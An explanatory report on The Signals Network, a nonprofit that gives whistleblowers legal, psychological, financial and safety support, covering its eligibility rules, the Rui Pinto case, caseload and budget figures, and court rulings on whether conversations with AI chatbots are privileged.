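# The Signals Network: legal, psychological and practical support for whistleblowers

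## What The Signals Network is and whom it takes on

The Signals Network (TSN) is a US nonprofit that gives free, individual support to whistleblowers. TSN defines a whistleblower as someone who has learned through work of a threat or harm to the public interest and has made it public, or is thinking of doing so. Its support includes legal advice, counselling, safe housing, help with the press, grants and help finding a new job. TSN works internationally, often alongside journalists whose sources need more protection than a newsroom can give.

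The law protects whistleblowers better than it used to, but it leaves gaps. The European Union adopted a whistleblower directive in 2019, but Rastello (2026) notes in *Why requests from would-be whistleblowers are surging*, on TSN's own blog, that employers there often face few consequences for retaliation such as dismissal, and that independent advice is hard to find. In *How we support whistleblowers*, TSN sorts the dangers into legal, physical, psychological and economic risks. These tend to occur together, so someone who has just lost a salary may need a lawyer and a therapist at the same time.

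Journalists, whistleblowers and lawyers founded The Signals Network (TSN) in 2017, according to its *Impact Report 2025*. The entrepreneur Gilles Raymond, whose media company News Republic had recently sold for $57 million, provided around $300,000 in seed money, according to *A New Collaboration Sets a Higher Bar for Working with Whistleblowers*, a Global Investigative Journalism Network article on TSN's first big project. Delphine Halgand-Mishra was TSN's executive director then and still is. She had been US director of the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders, where she worked closely with the family of Jeffrey Sterling, an imprisoned CIA whistleblower. She recalled that when she tried to draw attention to his case, "nobody cared".

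### From after publication to before the decision

TSN's role has changed a good deal since the 2018 pilot that GIJN described, which involved The Telegraph, Die Zeit, The Intercept, Mediapart and WikiTribune. Holger Stark, the investigations director at Die Zeit, recalled at least three times when a potential source withdrew and a major story collapsed because he and his colleagues could not guarantee the person legal, physical or psychological protection. Under the pilot, reporters would handle the information and someone else would look after the source.

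The five newsrooms published a joint call for insiders with knowledge of the misuse of big data, took turns monitoring an encrypted channel, and received each disclosure simultaneously under a shared embargo. A source who wanted a lawyer before publication could ask the journalists for names from TSN's list of lawyers who would act without charge. TSN stayed out of the reporting. It provided legal, emotional, logistical and public-relations help only after publication, when the journalists stepped back.

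The delay was meant to protect the source's identity. Halgand-Mishra told GIJN that it preserved the privileged relationship between the source, the journalist and the lawyer, and added, "we don't want to be a potential weakness in any legal case". If the nonprofit knew a source's name, an opponent could try to extract it. That is a good reason, but the delay meant that the pilot offered sources little more than a list of lawyers before publication, which is when Stark's three sources had backed out.

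The Signals Network's 2022 leaflet, *EPIC Support for Whistleblowers*, still stated that TSN "does not receive information from whistleblowers", who shared what they knew only with its partner media. Its individual support was for people already working with journalists. Technology workers who had not yet spoken out could get general material on their rights and how to speak up safely.

TSN has since begun helping people much earlier in a case. Its own lawyers now offer legal representation, including advice on the risks of talking to the press, even to people who are still undecided. Having in-house lawyers also partly addresses the worry of 2018, because attorney-client privilege, the rule that shields confidential legal advice from forced disclosure, covers clients who come to TSN for such advice. By 2025 the recommended time to contact TSN was "as early as possible", according to AIWI's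 *The Signals Network*, an entry in a directory of support for whistleblowers in artificial intelligence.

TSN's descriptions of itself are not fully up to date. The mission statement in its 2025 impact report still refers to "a selected group of whistleblowers who have contributed to published reports of significant ...". Taken literally, that would exclude anyone still undecided, but a few lines later TSN promises to help them too. The services page is the better guide to current practice.

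### The principles it states

The same few commitments recur across TSN's publications, though there is no single charter. TSN writes in *2025 in focus*, "We never put visibility above safety." Staff fit the support to the person, since one client may need a safe house and another only a careful referral. They do not share names or the content of a conversation with any third party without consent. The client may decide "whether to act, wait or not proceed at all", according to the impact report.

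That last commitment deserves scrutiny, because TSN has reasons to prefer that people speak. It grew out of the belief that society needs more whistleblowers, and a public case makes a far better story for donors than a private decision to keep quiet. The best evidence on the other side is TSN's own report that 78 of the 79 people it supported in 2025 stayed anonymous. Clients clearly do not have to go public under their own names to get help. But an anonymous client may still have given a reporter everything, and TSN does not publish how many of the 78 waited or dropped the matter, so the figure is weak evidence about whether clients feel pressure to speak.

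The one public case was that of Victoria Flores, a former commander at the Riverside County Sheriff's Office in California. In July 2025 she sued the sheriff and other senior officials, alleging retaliation after she raised concerns about wrongful deaths and unconstitutional force against inmates. She told her story to USA Today that September. TSN reports that it helped her set up secure communications, understand safe ways to disclose and prepare for what might follow. It also writes that she came forward when protections were "fully in place". Nobody outside the case can check that, and the protection came late in one respect, because her lawsuit already included a claim for wrongful termination.

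### Who qualifies

TSN's definition requires that the information concern a threat or harm to the public interest, and that the person have it "in the context of a work-based relationship", in the public or private sector. A journalist is often involved but need not be. TSN does not publish a threshold for the public interest, but it gives examples of the fields it covers, including public health, corporate and financial misconduct, government accountability and human rights abuses.

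AIWI's entry is more specific. It lists national security cases as a poor fit, along with cases that lack a strong public interest, such as individual labour disputes, though it adds that TSN will refer people to specialised attorneys. An employee unfairly passed over for promotion may have a good lawsuit, but the public has little stake in it. Real cases often mix personal grievances with matters of public interest. Flores's lawsuit combined claims about her own treatment, including gender discrimination, with allegations about deaths in custody, and the deaths gave it public weight.

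National security is a poor fit for TSN, which is a little odd given its origins. Edward Snowden, who disclosed the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance programmes in 2013, endorsed the 2018 pilot, and his lead attorney, Ben Wizner, belonged to the network of lawyers behind it.

TSN evaluates each person's circumstances separately, so meeting the definition does not guarantee help. It warns that "no whistleblower can reasonably rely on" any service in advance. Someone who writes to TSN is not a client until both sides have a signed retainer agreement; before then, the request is only under consideration.

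### Rui Pinto and the rule on illegally gathered information

The strictest condition in AIWI's entry is that TSN never accepts cases "where information was gathered in an illegal manner". TSN's own published wording is narrower. TSN says it does not "request, encourage or counsel" anyone to act unlawfully, which limits its own conduct but does not address what a client may already have done. TSN's best-known early case is hard to reconcile with AIWI's stricter version.

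Rui Pinto is the Portuguese creator of Football Leaks, a website that began publishing confidential documents about European football in 2015. He also gave millions of files to Der Spiegel and other media, which used them to report on how clubs and players avoided tax. After his arrest in Budapest in January 2019, TSN decided to give him legal and other support, and its board approved the decision, according to The Black Sea's *"Whistleblower of Football Leaks" arrested in Budapest*. In a statement that month, The Signals Network (2019) said it supported him because his revelations served the public interest, and noted that French and Swiss investigators were relying on his information. In April, TSN helped organize a press conference for him in Lisbon. In its announcement, The Signals Network (2019) acknowledged that he faced charges of hacking and attempted extortion, which his lawyers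 contested.

In September 2023 a Lisbon court convicted Pinto of five counts of unauthorised entry into computer systems, three of intercepting correspondence and one of attempted extortion, according to AP's *Court convicts Portuguese hacker in Football Leaks trial*. The extortion conviction was for trying to get between €500,000 and €1 million from the investment fund Doyen in return for not publishing damaging information, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' *Whistleblower Rui Pinto given four-year suspended sentence in Football Leaks trial*. He received a four-year suspended sentence, and an amnesty for young offenders covered dozens of other charges. An appeal court upheld the decision, according to a news-agency caption carried by TEGNA.

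In a second trial, a Lisbon criminal court acquitted him of all 241 remaining charges on 29 April 2026. The court ruled that prosecutors had charged him twice for the same course of conduct, not that he was innocent of accessing other people's mailboxes, as The Portugal Post's *Portugal's Supreme Court Blocks Double Trial of Football Leaks Whistleblower Rui Pinto* (2026) explains (the headline names the wrong court). In June the Constitutional Court rejected an appeal by the prosecutors, as RTP's *Tribunal Constitucional rejeita recurso do Ministério Público no caso Rui Pinto* (2026) reports. His 2023 conviction stands, as does a six-month suspended sentence in France for hacking the emails of the football club Paris Saint-Germain.

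So Pinto fails the reported rule, because he admitted the hacking in court, according to the German broadcaster DW. He also fails TSN's present definition, because he didn't get his information through a working relationship with the organisations whose systems he entered. He broke in from outside, and his targets included an investment fund, a law firm and the attorney general's office. Bonita Mersiades, who writes on football governance, accepted that the documents were authentic but questioned whether he counts as a whistleblower.

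TSN's decision is defensible on its timing, because in January 2019 no court had convicted Pinto of anything and the documents' value to investigators was already clear. That defence weakened in 2023, yet TSN's blog still called him "the Portuguese whistleblower behind Football Leaks" in autumn 2026. Most likely, the ban on illegally gathered information describes how TSN screens new requests now, and in 2019 TSN gave more weight to what the documents revealed than to how Pinto had obtained them. The ban is also vague where most employees would need it to be clear. AIWI does not say whether an engineer who breaches a confidentiality agreement by forwarding internal files home has gathered them illegally.

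Pinto could still lose his place in Portugal's witness protection programme. His protection was due to end on 10 October 2026, but the justice ministry announced the day before that he would stay in the programme for the time being, because the responsible commission had not properly told him its reasons or let him reply (Lima, *Proteção especial ao hacker Rui Pinto é mantida*). By the end of the month the commission had heard his defence and still intended to withdraw the protection, and his housing with it (Ferreira, 2026, *Comissão tutelada pelo ministério da Justiça mantém intenção de retirar proteção*). It had assessed the risk to him in July, before he received new threats.

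### How many people ask, and how many get help

TSN supported about six whistleblowers when Mersiades wrote about Pinto, and its caseload is now much larger. The figures below are all TSN's own. Those for 2023 and 2024 come from The Signals Network's *289% increase in 2025!* (2025), and those for 2025 come from the impact report. The last column is calculated by division.

| Year | Requests | People supported | Supported per 100 requests |
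|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 102 | 45 | 44 |
| 2024 | 151 | 40 | 26 |
| 2025 | 556 | 79 | 14 |

The last column only approximates an acceptance rate, because requests are counted in the year they arrive, while support can last for years. Some of the 79 people helped in 2025 may have first written in 2024. The half-year figures show how much this could matter. By the middle of 2025, TSN had received 249 requests and supported 56 people. In the second half, another 307 requests came in, but the number of people supported rose by only 23. Either TSN became much more selective within a few months, or the first-half count included many people it was already helping, or its staff had no time to take on more.

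The number of requests is also a poor estimate of the number of eligible people. It presumably includes labour disputes and other matters outside TSN's remit, as well as people who asked a question and never came back. TSN does not define "direct support" either, so a referral to an outside lawyer may or may not count.

Requests grew more than fivefold between 2023 and 2025, while the number of people supported less than doubled. TSN wrote in its impact report that it had set priorities so that everyone who needed immediate help in 2025 could receive it. A few months later, TSN's *This is a wake up call* (2026) reported 220 requests in the first quarter of 2026, up 219% on a year earlier, and admitted that the team could not help them all. A mid-year newsletter, *Awareness & More People Speaking Up* (2026), repeated that TSN could not respond to everyone.

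The Signals Network's *TSN Blog* reports a total of about 420 requests for six months of 2026. If those months are January to June, growth has slowed, though demand remains high. In that case, the second quarter brought about 200 requests, up about 11% from roughly 180 in the same quarter of 2025, after requests had more than tripled in the first quarter.

The mix of cases has shifted too. TSN ran a Tech Accountability Project in 2022, and 37 technology whistleblowers approached it between July 2022 and September 2023, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *Big Tech Accountability Depends on Better Protection for Whistleblowers*. AIWI's 2025 entry put technology at a third of about 40 recent cases, or about 13. TSN reported that 11% of the people it supported in 2025 as a whole, or about nine, came from technology and AI. Although many people associate TSN with Silicon Valley,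 government had the largest share at 26%, more than twice that of technology. Healthcare accounted for 12% and finance for 9%.

TSN's explanations for the rise fit that shift reasonably well. Rastello says more US government workers are getting in touch, which she links to the Trump administration's weakening of independent federal watchdogs. The Signals Network's *Meeting the Moment* (2025) reports that most requests in the first half of 2025 came from within the United States. Rastello also points to better public understanding of whistleblowing, greater corporate secrecy, and laws so complex that people want help with them. For example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission recently refused an award, a share of the money recovered, to someone who had tipped off the media first. Official bodies in the Netherlands and Slovakia have also seen increases, which suggests that TSN's growing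 fame does not fully explain the rise.

Several people came to TSN because ChatGPT had recommended it. Halgand-Mishra advises anyone considering a disclosure not to give a chatbot the details of their situation, so some of these clients may have taken their first risk before they contacted TSN. Chatbot referrals could also lower the share of requests that lead to support, even if TSN's standards stay the same, if they bring in more people whose problems TSN isn't set up to handle. TSN has not published how its 556 requesters found it.

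## Legal advice and preparation for the press

Journalists, lawyers, former whistleblowers and other partners referred three quarters of the 40 whistleblowers TSN supported in 2024 (The Signals Network, 2025). A typical referral comes from a reporter whose source has signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) and is afraid of breaking it. In an appeal to media sponsors, The Signals Network (2023) quoted Halgand-Mishra as saying that news organisations cannot provide legal help or safe housing "for ethical reasons". The obvious worry is that a newspaper that pays for its source's lawyer will look as if it bought the story.

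### The first message

TSN takes first messages through Signal, an encrypted messaging app, or ProtonMail, an encrypted email service. In *The Signals Network Whistleblower Protection Fund (WPF)*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) says people should not write from a work email account, device or network. Their message should include a short timeline, the kind of help they need and what they hope to achieve, with no documents attached. They can stay anonymous for the first consultation and don't need their own lawyer to request it.

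The rule about work devices guards against monitoring by employers. Dave Jochnowitz, who represents whistleblowers at the law firm Outten & Golden, told Rastello in *Why Whistleblowers Should be Wary of AI* that AI makes it much easier for employers to go through every email, keystroke and website visit. AIWI does not explain the rule about documents, but a file can identify the person who copied it, and sending it may breach a confidentiality agreement. It makes sense for a lawyer to ask how someone got the documents before anyone else receives them.

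TSN wants to hear from people early because, according to AIWI, that makes it easier to reduce risks and plan support. Some mistakes also can't be reversed. The person who was refused an award by the US Securities and Exchange Commission after tipping off the media needed to know about that risk before calling a reporter.

### What a court could force TSN to hand over

Attorney-client privilege lets TSN's lawyers refuse to disclose some of what a client tells them, even if a court demands it. Only TSN's promise of confidentiality protects other information. The US federal judge Jed Rakoff set out the usual test for privilege in a February 2026 ruling, *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*. The communication must be between a client and a lawyer, the client must intend to keep it confidential and do so, and its purpose must be to obtain or provide legal advice. Courts apply the test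 narrowly because privilege keeps relevant evidence out of a case.

The Signals Network makes roughly the same distinction. It treats communications with "TSN clients seeking legal advice" as privileged and everything else as confidential.

The difference between privilege and confidentiality matters mainly when someone demands TSN's records, for example an employer suing a former employee. Privilege gives TSN a legal ground for refusing. If the records are only confidential, TSN can argue that the demand is too broad or that the court should protect a source's identity, but if the judge still orders disclosure, TSN must comply or risk punishment for contempt. TSN promises to protect identities "to the fullest possible extent of the law", but that protection may be limited. AIWI is more explicit, warning in its *Contact Hub* that its conversations with people looking for help are not privileged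 and could come out in legal proceedings. It therefore advises people to leave out the details of their case.

This matters more at TSN than at an ordinary law firm because much of TSN's help isn't legal. If a client asks TSN's lawyer whether an interview would breach an NDA, that should meet the test, but a chat with another member of staff about job applications probably would not. Work on a press statement might, depending on how closely it is tied to legal advice. The safest course for clients is to raise sensitive facts with the lawyer first and ask what the rest of the team needs to know.

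No TSN lawyer is responsible for meeting a person's legal deadlines until that person has TSN's written notice and a signed retainer agreement. Some US retaliation claims expire after 30 days, so someone waiting for TSN's answer should keep looking for a lawyer elsewhere.

The first conversations may still have some protection, because US law generally extends privilege to a person who consults a lawyer about hiring them, even if the lawyer then declines. Two job adverts from The Signals Network, *Staff Attorney, Whistleblower Protection Program* (2023) and the later *Legal & Support Manager*, put a lawyer in charge of initial calls. But the later advert also gave TSN's leadership and a committee of its board a part in choosing clients, so people other than that lawyer may learn of a request. TSN's statement on privilege mentions only "clients", so it is unclear whether applicants are covered,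 which is another reason to keep the first message short.

### The warning about chatbots

A growing number of people describe their case to an AI chatbot before they speak to a lawyer. Halgand-Mishra (2026), in *Whistleblowers, Stop Talking to Generative AI Chatbots*, tells them to stop. She cites a Stanford study of six US companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which found that all six use chats to train their models by default. She also notes that a federal court ordered OpenAI to produce user logs in a copyright case. An employer fighting a whistleblower could ask for similar records. She also gives the example of Yahoo, which helped the Chinese government identify activists in the mid-2000s, who then went to prison.

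The Heppner ruling greatly strengthens the legal part of her warning. Bradley Heppner, a businessman whom prosecutors accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to work through his defence after learning he was the target of an investigation. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. His lawyers claimed privilege, partly because he had prepared the material to talk to them and had later shared it with them.

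Rakoff rejected the claim. Claude is not a lawyer, and the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect them, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. Rakoff found it a closer question whether Heppner had used Claude to get legal advice, but Heppner had acted without his lawyers' direction and Claude disclaims giving legal advice. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. Rakoff left open the possibility that a chatbot might count as a lawyer's agent if the lawyer had told the client to use it.

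The most worrying part for TSN's clients is in a footnote. Heppner had typed in things his lawyers had told him, and Rakoff held that even if that information was privileged, he had waived the privilege by sharing it. A whistleblower who pastes a lawyer's email into a chatbot to have it explained could therefore lose the privilege for that advice.

Other courts do not have to follow Rakoff's ruling, which concerned a criminal defendant. A Texas court has since held that privilege covered a consultation with ChatGPT in a commercial dispute, according to Gil (2026), *התייעצתם עם AI לפני שפניתם לעו"ד. תצטרכו לחשוף את השיחה?*, in the Israeli newspaper Globes. Lawyers also disagree about Rakoff's ruling. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends it against criticism from Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper,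 who runs a company that builds AI for courts. Halgand-Mishra's advice is still sound, because a whistleblower usually cannot know in advance which court will hear a dispute, and the record of the chat will already exist by the time a judge decides.

ChatGPT, which has referred people to TSN, gives much the same warning. When one of Halgand-Mishra's colleagues posed as a whistleblower and asked it whether it was safe to discuss her case, it answered that the chat created no attorney-client relationship and was not a secure channel. The answer was good, but it comes too late for users who have already told the whole story. Asking a chatbot which organisations help whistleblowers reveals far less than describing the employer and the evidence. Halgand-Mishra's warning against sharing sensitive details still applies, even when the referral is useful.

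Someone who isn't ready to contact anyone can read the free online Tech Worker Handbook. TSN compiled its legal section, *Legal* (2021). The page on *Working with Lawyers* explains which kind of lawyer suits which problem, how fees work and what to ask before signing a retainer. It also says that talking to a lawyer does not breach an NDA. Its questions for readers include whether their family supports them and whether they are prepared for a case that lasts several years. The guide does not give legal advice on individual situations, and readers should check whether laws have changed since 2021.

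### Assessing the case and finding the right lawyer

TSN's lawyers start by assessing the legal risks to the client and the likely consequences of disclosing the information. They consider the client's NDA, how the client obtained the evidence, and who will receive the information, because the law often protects a report to an authority better than a conversation with a journalist. The EU directive, for example, protects people who go public only under certain conditions, such as when they have reported the problem and the authorities have failed to act in time.

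A client can also use both routes. Joshua Farinella, an American, was general manager of a Choice Canning Company shrimp factory in Amalapuram, India. On 20 March 2024, The Outlaw Ocean Project, a journalism organisation, published an investigation based on his disclosures about food safety and labour abuses. TSN represented him and helped him file formal reports with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Customs and Border Protection, other federal agencies and members of Congress, according to *TSN-supported whistleblower, Joshua Farinella, needs to be listened to and protected*.

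The FDA then began refusing the company's shrimp after tests found veterinary drugs in recent shipments, according to The Signals Network's *Impact: U.S. agency inspects, refuses shrimp imports*. Jennifer Gibson, then TSN's legal director, said that without Farinella the contaminated shrimp would have been on supermarket shelves. Her claim is plausible because the FDA tests less than 1% of imports for antibiotics, but TSN's account does not establish whether the formal report, the article or the interest from Congress prompted the tests. An agency can test and refuse shipments, and press coverage can make it embarrassing for the agency not to use those powers. A year later, The Signals Network's *One Year On* (2025) again pointed to the import refusals and the reaction in Congress, but mentioned no enforcement over the alleged labour abuses.

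TSN has few lawyers of its own. Gibson became its first legal director in June 2022, five years after TSN was founded (Golden, 2022, *Whistleblower Protection Program New Legal Director*). TSN's *Our Team* no longer lists her. It lists Margaux Ewen as director of the Whistleblower Protection Program and no other legal post. It may leave out legal fellows or outside lawyers, but a team that small could hardly handle the legal problems of the 79 people TSN supported in 2025 without a lot of outside help.

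Much of TSN's legal service therefore consists of finding the right outside lawyer. A dismissed employee needs an employment lawyer, while someone who copied confidential files may need a criminal defence lawyer first. AIWI states that TSN secures pro bono (free) legal support for 70% of its clients. AIWI's entry is undated, but it counts 40 people supported in the past year, which matches TSN's total for 2024. If the percentage covers the same year, about 28 people received free legal support. AIWI does not say whether the other 30% relied on TSN's own lawyers, paid for a lawyer, or did not need one. It also does not say whether clients received a single consultation or years of representation.

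The same entry includes the line "Barred In: New York", which could easily put people off. In American legal English, a lawyer "barred in" a state is licensed to practise there. The line does not mean that TSN is banned from New York or takes only New Yorkers. A biography of Ewen on the National Whistleblower Day website uses the phrase in the same way, and AIWI's directory describes another support group, Psst, as "barred in California".

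The licence does affect what TSN can do for people elsewhere. A New York lawyer can generally represent a client before federal agencies, but usually needs a local colleague or special permission to appear in another state's courts. A client in France or Kenya needs someone who knows French or Kenyan law. TSN's job advert mentions working with local counsel, and AIWI says TSN offers privilege in "US-centered cases". People outside the United States may want to ask which country's rules would protect their conversations, and whether those rules cover a lawyer with an American licence.

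### Preparing to speak in public

TSN first helps clients decide whether to speak to the press by advising them on the risks. If they go ahead, it helps them shape their message and manage requests from journalists. The handbook's page *Working with the Press* suggests that a reporter contact other people at the same company to help hide the source's identity. It also tells readers to expect at least one journalist to take the company's side, and to keep attention on the information instead of defending themselves.

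TSN gave Victoria Flores, the former sheriff's commander, this kind of preparation, along with secure communications, before she spoke to the press. TSN says, "Support did not mean encouraging publicity." Flores's account, in TSN's *Impact*, has a different emphasis. She says she found TSN at her lowest point, that it gave her courage, and that without it she would "still be in the shadows". She is plainly grateful, and encouragement is not the same as pressure. But a frightened client may find it hard to separate advice about going public from the relief of having someone on her side.

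Suing before she spoke to the press probably helped her. Her main allegations were already in a court document when USA Today interviewed her about two months later, and US law generally gives journalists some protection from defamation claims when they report fairly on court filings. TSN does not say whether it advised her to sue first.

There is no good evidence that TSN offers whistleblowers a media training course or a set programme of practice interviews. AIWI lists "media training" among the services that support organisations in general provide, but for TSN it lists "media and communications consulting" and, separately, "educational workshops or training" on an unnamed subject. The training that TSN does describe is a free online course for reporters called Sensitive Source Safety Training, advertised in *How We Work With Journalists*. TSN's staff may well rehearse difficult questions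 with a client before an interview, as any competent adviser would, but in its published descriptions TSN promises advice and media management.

### Hearings in Washington and Brussels

A hearing carries risks that an interview does not, since the witness often testifies under oath and the politicians choose the subject. Anika Collier Navaroli was the most senior expert on Twitter's US safety policy team when a crowd attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. She gave evidence to the House committee investigating the attack and went public in The Washington Post in September 2022. In February 2023, the House Oversight Committee called her to a hearing on a different subject, Twitter's handling of a story about Hunter Biden's laptop.

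TSN represented Navaroli, and the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower organisation founded in 1977, joined as co-counsel for the hearing, according to *Twitter Whistleblower Anika Collier Navaroli to Testify at House Oversight Hearing* (2023). A third group, the Project On Government Oversight, helped prepare her. Having three organisations support one witness was reasonable because she had to answer questions on the committee's chosen topic and still make her own point about the attack. She made that point by telling the committee that Twitter's leaders "bent and broke their own rules" to protect dangerous speech. TSN is a small organisation, so bringing in lawyers with decades of experience in Washington was sensible.

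Mark MacGann, a former Uber lobbyist, had given more than 124,000 company records to The Guardian, which shared them with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). In October 2022 he was due to address the European Parliament's employment committee alongside Uber's head of EU public policy, and he threatened to withdraw over the shared panel. ICIJ's *‘We co-opted democracy,’ Uber Files whistleblower tells European Parliament* reports that TSN wrote to Dragoș Pîslaru, the member of parliament leading the hearing, saying the arrangement would increase MacGann's legal risk and expose him to "additional, unnecessary, trauma".

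Pîslaru's office put MacGann and Uber on separate panels. The change therefore came from the Parliament, not the European Commission, whose jobs commissioner, Nicolas Schmit, was scheduled to speak on the first panel with MacGann, according to Wired-Gov's *Parliament hosts Uber files whistleblower to discuss lobbying and workers’ rights* (2022). TSN's letter presumably helped, but MacGann was the main speaker, so his threat to stay away also gave the committee a strong reason to agree. The committee lost very little by doing so, since Uber still spoke later in the hearing.

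## Psychological care, safety, money and life after disclosure

TSN cited trauma as well as legal risk when it objected to Mark MacGann's joint panel with Uber. Years earlier, whistleblowers it consulted about its 2018 pilot had named psychological and emotional support as a key unmet need. Halgand-Mishra told GIJN that this came as a surprise.

### Finding a therapist

TSN's staff refer clients to therapists in its network, and the Whistleblower Protection Fund can help with the cost. TSN said in mid-2025 that its staff also take late-night calls from people struggling with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), anxiety and depression. It does not publish how long clients wait for a therapist, how many sessions they get or which languages the therapists speak. Someone in crisis while waiting for a therapist needs a doctor or a local emergency line.

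A therapist from outside the company matters partly because some employers have used psychiatry against whistleblowers. *Mental Health Problems Among Whistleblowers* (Van der Velden, Pecoraro and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier findings that 10% to 42% of whistleblowers, depending on the study, had to see a psychiatrist as a reprisal.

US law generally protects what a patient tells a therapist, but a whistleblower who sues for emotional distress may have to hand over some therapy records. Clients considering a lawsuit should ask their lawyer about this early, though the risk is a poor reason to put off treatment.

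### How whistleblowers' mental health compares

Van der Velden and colleagues surveyed 27 Dutch people who had reported misconduct outside their organisation, for example to an inspectorate or the media. They matched each of them with five people of the same sex, age group, education and family situation from a representative national panel. On a short questionnaire about mental health in the past month, 44.4% of the whistleblowers scored in the worst fifth of everyone in the study, against 7.4% of the 135 matched people. (The published table gives 19 people for the matched group, which looks like a misprint, since 7.4% of 135 is 10.) Whistleblowers also did worse than people with work disabilities, of whom 34.0% scored that badly. The rate among cancer patients was 23.8%, but the difference from whistleblowers was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, employment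 and other characteristics.

The study's best-known finding is that about 85% of the whistleblowers had "severe or very severe" symptoms on at least one of five scales. *The hidden mental health burden of corruption in healthcare*, a 2026 review, repeats this figure. But "severe" here means roughly the worst 20% of the general population on each scale, so many ordinary people would also score as severe on at least one of the five. If the scales were unrelated, 67% would. Because anxious people also tend to sleep badly, the actual share is somewhere between 20% and 67%. It is fairer to compare each scale separately. On each of the scales for anxiety, depression, distrust of others and sleeping problems, between 46% and 54% of whistleblowers had severe symptoms, against 20% of the population.

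That is still a large gap, but the survey cannot show how much of it disclosure caused, because nobody measured the participants' health before they spoke up. The participants also came through two Dutch support organisations, which probably see more people in trouble than people whose disclosure went smoothly. This sampling problem matters less for TSN, whose clients have also asked for help.

Thirteen of the 27 had symptoms severe enough to suggest a mental disorder, and five of those 13 had seen no mental health service in the past year, which may be the most useful result for TSN. People who had spoken up before 2012 were in no better health than those who did so later. This suggests that the problems last for years, although a sample this small could easily miss a real difference. The study makes a good case that whistleblowers need therapy, but it cannot show which kind helps, and Van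 der Velden and colleagues knew of no randomised trial of any support for whistleblowers.

### What TSN tells journalists

Reporters often see a source's distress before a therapist does. Halgand-Mishra gave reporters advice in slides for a 2025 GIJN event, drawing on training with the Dart Center for Journalism and Trauma.

A reporter should explain how they would like to work, and ask permission before raising a painful subject. If the source becomes upset, the reporter can offer to pause or change the topic. At the end, the reporter should repeat back what they have understood, check whether the conversation was all right, and explain what will happen next and when. These steps give the source some control over the conversation, though not over the article. They take very little effort, and the source has less to worry about when they know when to expect the next call.

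If a source mentions suicidal thoughts, Halgand-Mishra tells reporters to respond directly, speak by phone as soon as possible and point the person to help. In her example of an exchange on Signal, the reporter thanks the source for their trust, says that whistleblowers often need psychological support and offers to talk immediately. The reporter also mentions that TSN is looking for a therapist and that the source will see a doctor later that day.

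Reporters can copy that reply only if TSN has already taken the person on, and TSN cannot help everyone who asks. A reporter who promises a therapist and can't deliver one may make things worse, so it would be wise to have the number of a local crisis service ready before a difficult interview. TSN's online course, developed with the Reynolds Journalism Institute, goes into more detail. Halgand-Mishra's slides listed it for early 2026, but according to TSN it was still in final testing around the middle of the year.

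### Security checks and safe houses

TSN works with outside specialists who assess a client's security online and offline. It does not publish what they check, but such assessments usually consider who might want to identify or harm the client, and how easily they could do so through the client's phone, accounts or home address.

TSN helps arrange a temporary safe house for clients whose lives are under threat. The fund can also pay for temporary relocation and security, and AIWI says applications take one to two days to process. Someone in immediate danger should call the police instead, unless the police are involved in the threat. TSN said it needed more money in 2026 to provide quicker access to emergency relocation.

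eTeknix's *Tech Industry Whistleblowers Offered Witness Protection Scheme* likened TSN's help to a witness protection programme. The comparison promises far too much. A state programme can provide police guards, a new legal identity and permanent resettlement, usually for witnesses in criminal cases. TSN can find someone a place to stay for a while, but it has no police powers and cannot issue a passport or a visa. Even state protection can end, as Rui Pinto's dispute with the Portuguese authorities shows.

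TSN's budget is also too small to resettle many people. It set aside $105,000 for its protection programme in 2025–26. At an assumed rent of $2,500 a month, the whole sum would pay for 42 months of housing, shared among all its clients. The money would go further if partners lent TSN rooms for free, but TSN does not say whether they do.

In *I can't tell you what I'm working on*, a letter to supporters, Halgand-Mishra (2025) explained that she could not reveal whom TSN had put in a safe house that week, or in which country. Even linking TSN to a particular article could put an anonymous source at greater risk. That risk is a sound reason to keep individual cases secret, but a weaker reason to withhold annual figures such as the number of people housed and the typical length of stay, neither of which TSN publishes.

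### What the fund pays for

According to AIWI, the Whistleblower Protection Fund can pay for lawyers, court fees, relocation, security, mental health care, career support, public relations and living expenses, except long-term ones. Support can be a single payment or continue for some time. The fund works best for costs that whistleblowers have not yet incurred, so they should apply before paying a large bill. TSN considers applicants' assets and other funding. Applicants need legal representation for a formal application, but not for a first consultation.

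AIWI says dozens of whistleblowers benefit from the fund every year. *EPIC Support to Whistleblowers*, a leaflet from The Signals Network (TSN), gives a lower count for 2024, when 13 of the 40 people TSN helped received direct financial support. Both could be true if AIWI includes people whose therapist or landlord TSN paid directly, but a prospective client is probably more likely to get advice and referrals than a grant.

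In April 2025 the fund was "nearly empty", and TSN considered cutting the fund, the protection programme and its staff. It appealed to donors instead, and they gave enough to stabilise the fund. Clients partway through therapy therefore depend to some extent on TSN's future fundraising.

TSN's impact report gives a budget for July 2025 to June 2026, with revenue of $856,000 and expenses of $738,000. The shares below are calculated from that budget.

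| Expense | Amount | Share of expenses |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | $434,000 | 59% |
| Consultants | $146,000 | 20% |
| Whistleblower Protection Program | $105,000 | 14% |
| Overhead | $39,000 | 5% |
| Travel | $14,000 | 2% |

The small share for the protection programme isn't good evidence of waste, because much of what The Signals Network (TSN) offers is the time of its own staff, who assess cases, give legal advice and answer the phone at night. Their salaries presumably come under personnel. TSN does not break that line down, so outsiders can't tell how much of it goes on clients and how much on fundraising and publicity.

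Divided among the 79 people TSN supported in 2025, the $105,000 comes to about $1,330 each, and total expenses come to about $9,300 each. Neither figure is a real cost per person, because the 79 people were counted over a calendar year and the budget covers a financial year that starts in July. The lower figure also leaves out staff time, and the higher one includes work unrelated to individual clients. Costs also vary widely between clients, since a referral may cost TSN almost nothing and a month in a safe house may cost thousands. If a third of clients received money, as in 2024, the $105,000 would come to about $4,000 per recipient. That could pay for several months of weekly therapy but would cover little work by an American lawyer who charges by the hour, which is why TSN needs lawyers who work for free.

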